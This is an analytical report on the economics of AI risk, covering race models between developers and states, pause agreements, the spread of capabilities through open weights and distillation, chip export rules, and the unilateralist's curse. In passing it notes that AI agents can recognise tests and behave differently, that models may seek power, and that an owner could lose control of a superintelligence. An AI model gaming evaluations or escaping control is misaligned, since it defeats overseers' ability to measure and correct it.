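How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people must become 55 times richer before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years and means accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the benefit shrinks faster, which they describe with a higher coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years,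 when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and society should never start the AI.

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%, so the model can't be used to decide what anyone should do, but it helps explain why people disagree. With a coefficient of 2, the average American would accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% for 10% growth, but someone with half the average consumption would accept up to 4%. The rich have the least to gain from more consumption, so if wealthy executives accept large risks, they probably also care about something else, such as power, prestige or curing diseases.

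The second model has a single risk of extinction, which society faces when it first uses the AI. It also allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
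| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because money can make people only so much better off. Longer lives justify far more risk, because a lower chance of dying directly offsets the added danger of death from AI. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90% if AI also extends everyone's life, because future people would live longer too.

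This last result depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this assumption, and that rejecting it could justify more caution. His model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. According to Thompson, Jones later estimated that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

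The option to wait changes the decision considerably. If an AI would raise growth to 10% and halve the death rate but carried a 5% risk of extinction, a society with a risk aversion of 2 should use it rather than give it up forever, because the risk is well below the 29% maximum it should accept. But a rough calculation with Jones's numbers suggests that society should wait a year if safety work in that time would bring the risk below about 4.4%.

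A developer has much less reason to wait. In the earlier example, it would bear 1% of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster, so lowering the risk by 0.6 percentage points would save it an expected $600 million. If a year's delay cost it $1 billion, it would deploy at once, even though waiting would spare everyone else an expected $59 billion in harm.

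## How competition affects spending on safety

A delay mainly costs a developer income if it has no rivals, but a developer with rivals may also be overtaken. In a race, where being ahead is itself worth something, being overtaken can be a far greater loss than the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an everyday commercial case, in which a company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

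Mathematical models of such races give results ranging from complete safety to near-certain disaster, depending mainly on how far apart the rivals are, what each would lose by coming second, and how much a disaster would hurt whoever caused it.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that this AI works safely is the winning team's *s*, whatever levels the other teams chose. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

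Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and the enmity is 0.5. If both take every precaution, the leader wins, which is worth 0.5 to the team behind. But that team could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it. The leader can get back in front by cutting its own safety, and the team behind can then cut further. Each round makes overtaking less attractive:

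| Leader's safety | Value to the other team of losing | Value to the other team of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To overtake at that point, the other team would have to accept an 80% chance of disaster, and it would do no better than by losing. In general, if the lead is Δ, overtaking is worth *s* − Δ and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when

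*s* = Δ/*e*,

which is the leader's level of safety, up to a maximum of 1.

In the example, the chance of disaster is therefore 60%. If the enmity is 1 instead of 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

Both teams end up worse off when they cut precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected value is 0.4 and the other team's is 0.2. If both had kept all their precautions, these values would have been 1 and 0.5.

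These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work, such as making an agent follow instructions, improves the product.

The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, because two companies can have high enmity without any ill will. It measures how much worse off a team is if its rival succeeds instead, as a fraction of how much worse off it is if there is a disaster instead. Suppose winning is worth $10 billion to a company and losing is worth nothing. If a disaster would cost the company $10 billion, the enmity is 10/20, or 0.5. If a disaster would cost it $90 billion, the enmity is 10/100, or 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. A company will therefore race harder if it expects most of the harm from a disaster to fall on other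 people.

### More rivals and more information

To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With a *μ* of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

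| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With a *μ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

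In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of money and talent among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

Knowing more about capability can raise the danger by giving teams a reason to cut safety. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has little reason to make a small cut, because it is unlikely to change who wins. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble on cutting safety. If two teams learn that they are almost level, each knows that a small cut would decide the race. A team that learns it is far ahead has less reason to cut safety, but this brings no improvement in the two-team cases in the table, where teams with no information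 were already completely safe.

Knowing more about other teams' capabilities can reduce the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities, compared with 42% when they know everyone's. When skipping precautions can make up for almost any lack of skill, knowing more helps mainly because teams that are far behind give up.

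### What luck changes

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is low, a state that is behind may still make the discovery first. When *m* is very high, the smallest lead settles the matter.

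Solving their equations for the same two teams, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, shows how much luck matters:

| Decisiveness | Leader's chance of winning if both are equally safe | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 15% |
| 10 | 88% | 51% |
| 20 | 98% | 64% |
| No luck | 100% | 60% |

When luck plays a large part, cutting safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, so neither team does so. The danger is greatest when luck plays a very small part, because the team behind takes more risks than the leader and still occasionally wins.

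Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, knowing each other's capabilities becomes more dangerous once decisiveness passes about 6. They also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, since neither side then gets the full benefit of its own caution. This assumption fits AI companies better than the original one, that only the winner's safety matters, because the companies that come second and third also release their systems.

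Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed and the American and British governments thought a bomb was achievable. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which by itself would explain much of the haste and secrecy.

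The missile race of the 1950s shows that a country may race just because it wrongly believes it is behind. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

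### Which racers cut corners

The original model suggests that close races are the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a more complicated conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, deploy a weaker version it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

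The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. In that case, the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it may deploy a version it barely understands, because that is its only chance of winning. The race then becomes less dangerous if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner only somewhat behind may cut a corner.

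*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, gives this some support. In the experiment, 341 people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger rewards, and players often chose it even at the highest level of risk to themselves. The main finding was that falling behind drove players to choose it. The experiment is only weak evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and much more to lose than people playing a game.

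### When safer technology makes racers bolder

Better safety technology can increase the total danger if it leads competitors to use a riskier system they would otherwise have avoided. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose a state uses a weaker system with a 5% chance of disaster because the strongest one has a 21% chance. If researchers reduce the 21% to 16% and the state switches, its risk more than triples.

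Stafford and colleagues find that a safety improvement can make disaster more likely in a race. In one example, with two states and an enmity of 0.3, each attempt to use the most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back while one is ahead. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind holds back. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. An improvement that lowers the chance from just above one of these thresholds to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

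The two-team race gives the same result if we drop the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Let *h* be its chance of doing so, and let better safety technology reduce *h*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the outcome is:

| Chance of disaster with no precautions (*h*) | Leader's safety | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 64% |
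| 83% | 0.20 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 8% |

The first improvements increase the danger because they make overtaking less risky. The trailing team drops more of its precautions, and the leader has to do the same to stay ahead. Once the trailing team has no precautions left to drop, every further improvement reduces the danger.

Small safety improvements to a very dangerous technology are therefore the most likely to backfire, while large ones should still help. At an enmity of 1, the team behind already takes no safety precautions, so even the first improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety research is more likely to reduce the danger when enmity is high. None of this is a good reason to avoid safety research, but a developer can't count the full improvement as a reduction in risk if its rivals respond by moving faster.

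### How much being first is worth

All these results depend on a large reward for winning. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, lists the usual advantages of being first. A company can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do.

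A company that enters later has advantages too, because it can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and find out how regulators will react. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they wait to learn from a rival's experience.

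The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen so quickly that a company that reaches that level a year later can often sell it for much less. This suggests that the lasting commercial reward for being first is modest. The reward could be far larger for an agent that speeds up its developer's own research, because a short lead might then turn into a long one.

Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as companies do in many industries. A company that expects to be selling AI in ten years has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason for caution that is missing from models of a race with a single winner. But it also faces constant pressure to hurry, because rivals release new systems every few months.

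### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet competition has not led them to abandon safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers hold these companies accountable for their failures. Together, these pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

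The two-team race shows why a minimum standard can work so well. Suppose a regulator bans any AI with a safety level below 0.5. The trailing team can't go below that, so a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can win with a safety level of 0.7, which is higher than the law requires. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. With a minimum of 0.8, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

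The comparison with drugs holds only if somebody can measure safety before a product goes on sale. A drug company can do this by testing a medicine on people who resemble its future patients. Tests of an AI agent are less reliable because the agent can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Customers can enforce a standard themselves if they can see which products are safer and are willing to pay for them. But Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge how likely a complex AI system is to fail in some rare and serious way. Customers also have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

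Lawsuits can't recover more than a company can pay. Both lawsuits and lost sales also come after the harm, which may be too late if the technology advances very quickly or the harm is irreversible. Competition is therefore fairly compatible with safety when failures are visible, limited and traceable to one company, but much more dangerous when they are rare, enormous and hard to detect in advance.

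### Whether racing defeats itself

If the technology is dangerous enough, racing may be irrational even for the winner. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this argument about a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour a race usually assume that such an AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption and argue that it makes the race self-defeating, for three reasons:

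- A rival that expected to be at the other side's mercy might attack its data centres before it finished. If the project's security were poor, the rival could steal the AI instead and keep up.
- An AI that could defeat the world's armies would also threaten its owner's survival if the owner lost control of it. A race leaves less time to learn how to control it.
- Whoever controlled such an AI could also dominate their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

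*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Many people think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with the following values for one state:

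| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than 50%. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 12 instead of 2, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the state should race however confident it was that its rival would hold back. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a state could win the race and benefit from winning.

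Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that fear of a rival can outweigh even a risk to everyone's survival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it builds one. Holding back is better only if an agreement, or the American decision to hold back, lowers the chance that China builds one to below 10%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that China's behaviour depends on the American decision, because racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

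Even the risk of an enormous disaster may not deter a developer from deploying an AI system if a rival will soon deploy an equally risky one regardless. If only the first deployment matters, deploying first changes who gets the prize but not the chance of disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model in which players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe.

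In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when each of these outcomes would occur. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and they allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. When the harm is small and two states are almost level, both race. When it is large enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, there may be a trust dilemma, or the leading state may pause while the weaker one races to overtake it.

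A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. The 15% is a rough estimate based on surveys of experts, but a state's decision depends on how large its leaders believe the danger to be.

### When companies would slow down together

The same question arises for companies. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers suggest a trust dilemma, although an executive risks little by supporting a pause that nobody expects.

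*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which reports this exchange, shows why it matters so much whether companies can see what their rivals do. In its model, a company that stops developing can't start again. If companies see at once when a rival stops, they all stop before the danger passes a certain level, because each knows that if it stops, the others will too. If the news travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes.

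A company has less reason to stop first if it suspects its rival would never stop. Finding out somewhat faster whether the rival has stopped can then make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If companies can find out much faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. Openness can therefore help or harm. It can encourage a company to cut corners by revealing that a rival is close behind, or give it a reason to slow down by revealing that the rival has done so.

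Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets two companies speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the leading AI gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. What they do depends on how the danger of racing compares with two thresholds:

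- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they race.
- Between the two thresholds, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can keep pace with safety research, and racing whatever happens is no longer a stable strategy.

In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, two companies that are level would each earn 16% more by keeping pace with safety than by racing. But if a company with a small lead slowed down while its rival kept racing, it would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Both could therefore keep racing even though neither wants to.

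In the simplest version of this model, faster safety research lowers both thresholds because developers gain less by going ahead without waiting for it. This differs from risk compensation, in which research makes a dangerous system safer to deploy now. Research that shortens the wait is more likely to encourage restraint.

Secrecy, by contrast, makes breaking an agreement more tempting, because a company that can develop a model privately for a long time can build a larger lead before its rival sees the model and responds.

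The companies in this model consider only their own profits. If they also cared about harm to other people, they would be more willing to slow down. But the model assumes they agree about the danger. If one company thinks the danger is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 1.2, the first has no reason to slow down even if it trusts the second completely.

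## How many actors can build such agents, and how their caution differs

The danger from powerful agents depends on how many actors can get hold of one and how careful each actor is. Two companies that can watch each other may manage to slow down together, but fifty would find that much harder, and thousands of people running copies of a downloaded model could hardly do it at all. Each actor's caution matters because one careless actor may be enough to do great harm.

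### How ability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper AI. More developers can afford to reach a given level of ability, which they call the access effect. Every developer can also get more from an unchanged budget, which they call the performance effect. In their model, a developer that spends *i* on training gets a performance of

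*f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts money into computation and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Better hardware improves *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017, for example, but only $5 in 2021.

Suppose the first agent able to run a large company costs $10 billion to train. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold, as in the earlier forecasting example, the same training gets 4.1 times cheaper each year:

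| Training budget | Who might have it | Wait after the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Frontier developer | None |
| $1 billion | Large company or mid-sized state | 1.6 years |
| $100 million | Well-funded start-up | 3.3 years |
| $1 million | University group | 6.5 years |

By the time the start-up catches up, a developer that still spends $10 billion can do training that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep their lead and be the first to encounter new abilities, including dangerous ones. In practice, the leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else and stopped publishing their best methods, which widens the gap.

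A lead in AI capability is worth less once further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. A lead also protects people only where defence is feasible. The owner of a better model could use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker one had designed.

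The model assumes at first that every developer has to train its own AI. There are cheaper ways to get one.

### The price of training, copying and downloading

Training a frontier model is the most expensive way to enter the field, and few companies can afford it. In a review of 2025, the AI newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models (those whose weights stay private) and described the open-weight market as far more crowded.

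A developer can save much of the work by copying a stronger model. In distillation, it sends that model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. For an agent, it can collect whole sequences of actions. A million worked examples of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at $10 per million. The stronger model's developer may have spent vastly more on learning to produce such answers.

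A developer that copies a stronger model by training on its answers still needs a capable model of its own to train and continued access to the stronger one. Copying alone is also a poor way to overtake the stronger model.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay for its training, but does need hardware to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, makes some of the best open-weight models, and its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, running a copy day and night costs about $470,000 a year. Thousands of companies, many criminal groups and practically every government could pay that, and anyone who needs the model for only a day could rent the chips for about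 $1,300.

One decision to publish a model's weights can therefore increase the number of actors able to build such agents from a handful to thousands. Theft could do the same, although a thief has reason not to share the weights. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of highly capable models.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

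The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score and find out when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index of AI progress. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

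Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that agents can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give separate estimates for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

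| Source | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best open-weight model | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

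The last two rows suggest that public tests make open-weight models look more capable than they are. For unfamiliar work, eight to ten months may be a more accurate estimate of their lag. All these figures compare models that the public can use, and the leading companies may reach the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

The gap in ability between closed and open-weight models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla calculates that with a 4.4-month lead, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. If the longest task that AI can finish now doubles every 3.6 months, the same lead means closed models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

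Even so, a lag of three to ten months is short. At recent growth rates in spending and efficiency, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget would be about a year behind. The best open-weight developers trail by less than that, so they must either spend more than a tenth as much or get some of their models' ability more cheaply, for instance through distillation and published research.

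Hacking ability matters most here because it is the strongest reason to think that powerful AI agents already exist. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind, then by May or June 2027 anyone will be able to download one that hacks about as well as Astra.

Frontier abilities reach home computers after a delay. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the abilities frontier models had shown a year or less earlier. The delay may be longer for agents, because an agent that works for days needs more memory than a chatbot and can fail in more ways.

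### What keeps the number small

Chips are the main obstacle for Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models. American rules limit the export of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US government began requiring a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it aims to stop companies from getting around the export limits through remote access (BIS, 2026).

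According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

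Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A published model falls a day further behind every day until the next one replaces it, so a longer interval increases the average lag. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. If every new model started two months behind, the average lag would be five months with a six-month interval and eight months with a 12-month one. The effect on Moonshot could be larger, since less computing would probably also make each model weaker. But other developers could publish good models in the meantime.

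OpenAI and Anthropic are also blocking distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that this and the US chip curbs are together delaying GLM-5.5, the next major model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as a threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

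These measures make it harder to train or copy a model, but do little to stop anyone running one. A data centre could stay below the American threshold and still run about 40 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 for its Chinese customers. Chip controls also cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. They can delay the next generation of open-weight agents, perhaps by several months, but it is too early to measure the effect.

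### Why the number matters

Suppose each actor with a powerful agent has a 2% chance of deploying it recklessly. If there are *N* actors and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^*N*.

The total chance is about 10% for five actors and 64% for 50. To keep it at 10% with 50 actors, each would have to be about ten times as careful, lowering its own chance from 2% to 0.2%.

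Real decisions are not independent, however. Developers use similar methods and may trust the same tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used safety test is badly flawed. If it is, each actor has a 20% chance of deploying an agent it should have held back, and if it isn't, nobody does. Each actor's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is very different:

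| Actors | Independent decisions | Shared safety test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |

The shared test makes dangerous deployments less likely to occur at all, but worse when they do, because with 50 actors, about ten would deploy dangerous agents at around the same time.

Which column is more realistic depends on the danger. Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same hidden flaws, so the chances that it will seek power are correlated across users. Users' intentions and security vary much more, so the independent column is a better guide to misuse. Actors also influence one another, since a reckless deployment that makes money may encourage others to follow and a public disaster may deter them.

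The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally careful. Suppose instead that one of five actors has a 9.6% chance of a reckless deployment and the other four have 0.1% each. The average is still 2%, and the chance that at least one deploys recklessly is still about 10%. If the careless actor dropped out, that chance would fall to 0.4%, but losing a careful one would change it very little. The number of careless actors therefore matters more than the total number, and more actors are dangerous mainly because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one.

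### The unilateralist's curse

The number of actors can matter even if all of them are careful and want only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a project that any one of *N* actors could carry out alone. Its true value to the world is *V*, but each actor sees only an estimate with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead is

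1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. The most optimistic actor decides for all, and in a larger group the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a project has a value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging its value to be positive. Their formula assumes independent errors. The last column below repeats the calculation assuming that half the variance of each error comes from something all the actors share, such as the same misleading research.

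| Actors | Chance that somebody goes ahead, independent errors | Chance with partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

Shared errors weaken the curse but don't remove it.

One of the paper's real cases is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good. In another case, the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and his disclosure set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

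Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern closely. If ten developers have similar models and nine think publishing the weights is too dangerous, the tenth can still make such a model permanently available to everyone. Deploying an agent on a company's own computers fits less well, because the company can switch its agent off and the other nine can keep holding theirs back. The result also depends on who deploys the agent, since some developers would monitor it better than others. Companies also profit from deployment, so they may deploy an agent even when they expect it to do the world more harm than good.

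An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. An actor who sees that everyone else with the same opportunity has declined it should suspect their own judgment is mistaken. The curse does no harm when a project is good, because someone will probably do it even if others are too cautious.

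### How developers' caution differs

Developers with models of similar ability take very different precautions. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology, where it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that involved attacking computers or doing biological research with possible military uses.

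Moonshot was more careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that, before publishing the weights in November 2026, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the text and practice tasks used in training. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

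This was a real sacrifice, but the precautions removed only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor, which had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The release still gave far more hacking ability to anyone who wanted it. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, as Moonshot explains on its Kimi blog, and would have kept most of what K3 knew. General skill at programming also helps with hacking.

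Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under this standard, each time a closed model gets better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open-weight model. Outside pressure may also have influenced Moonshot's decision. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws.

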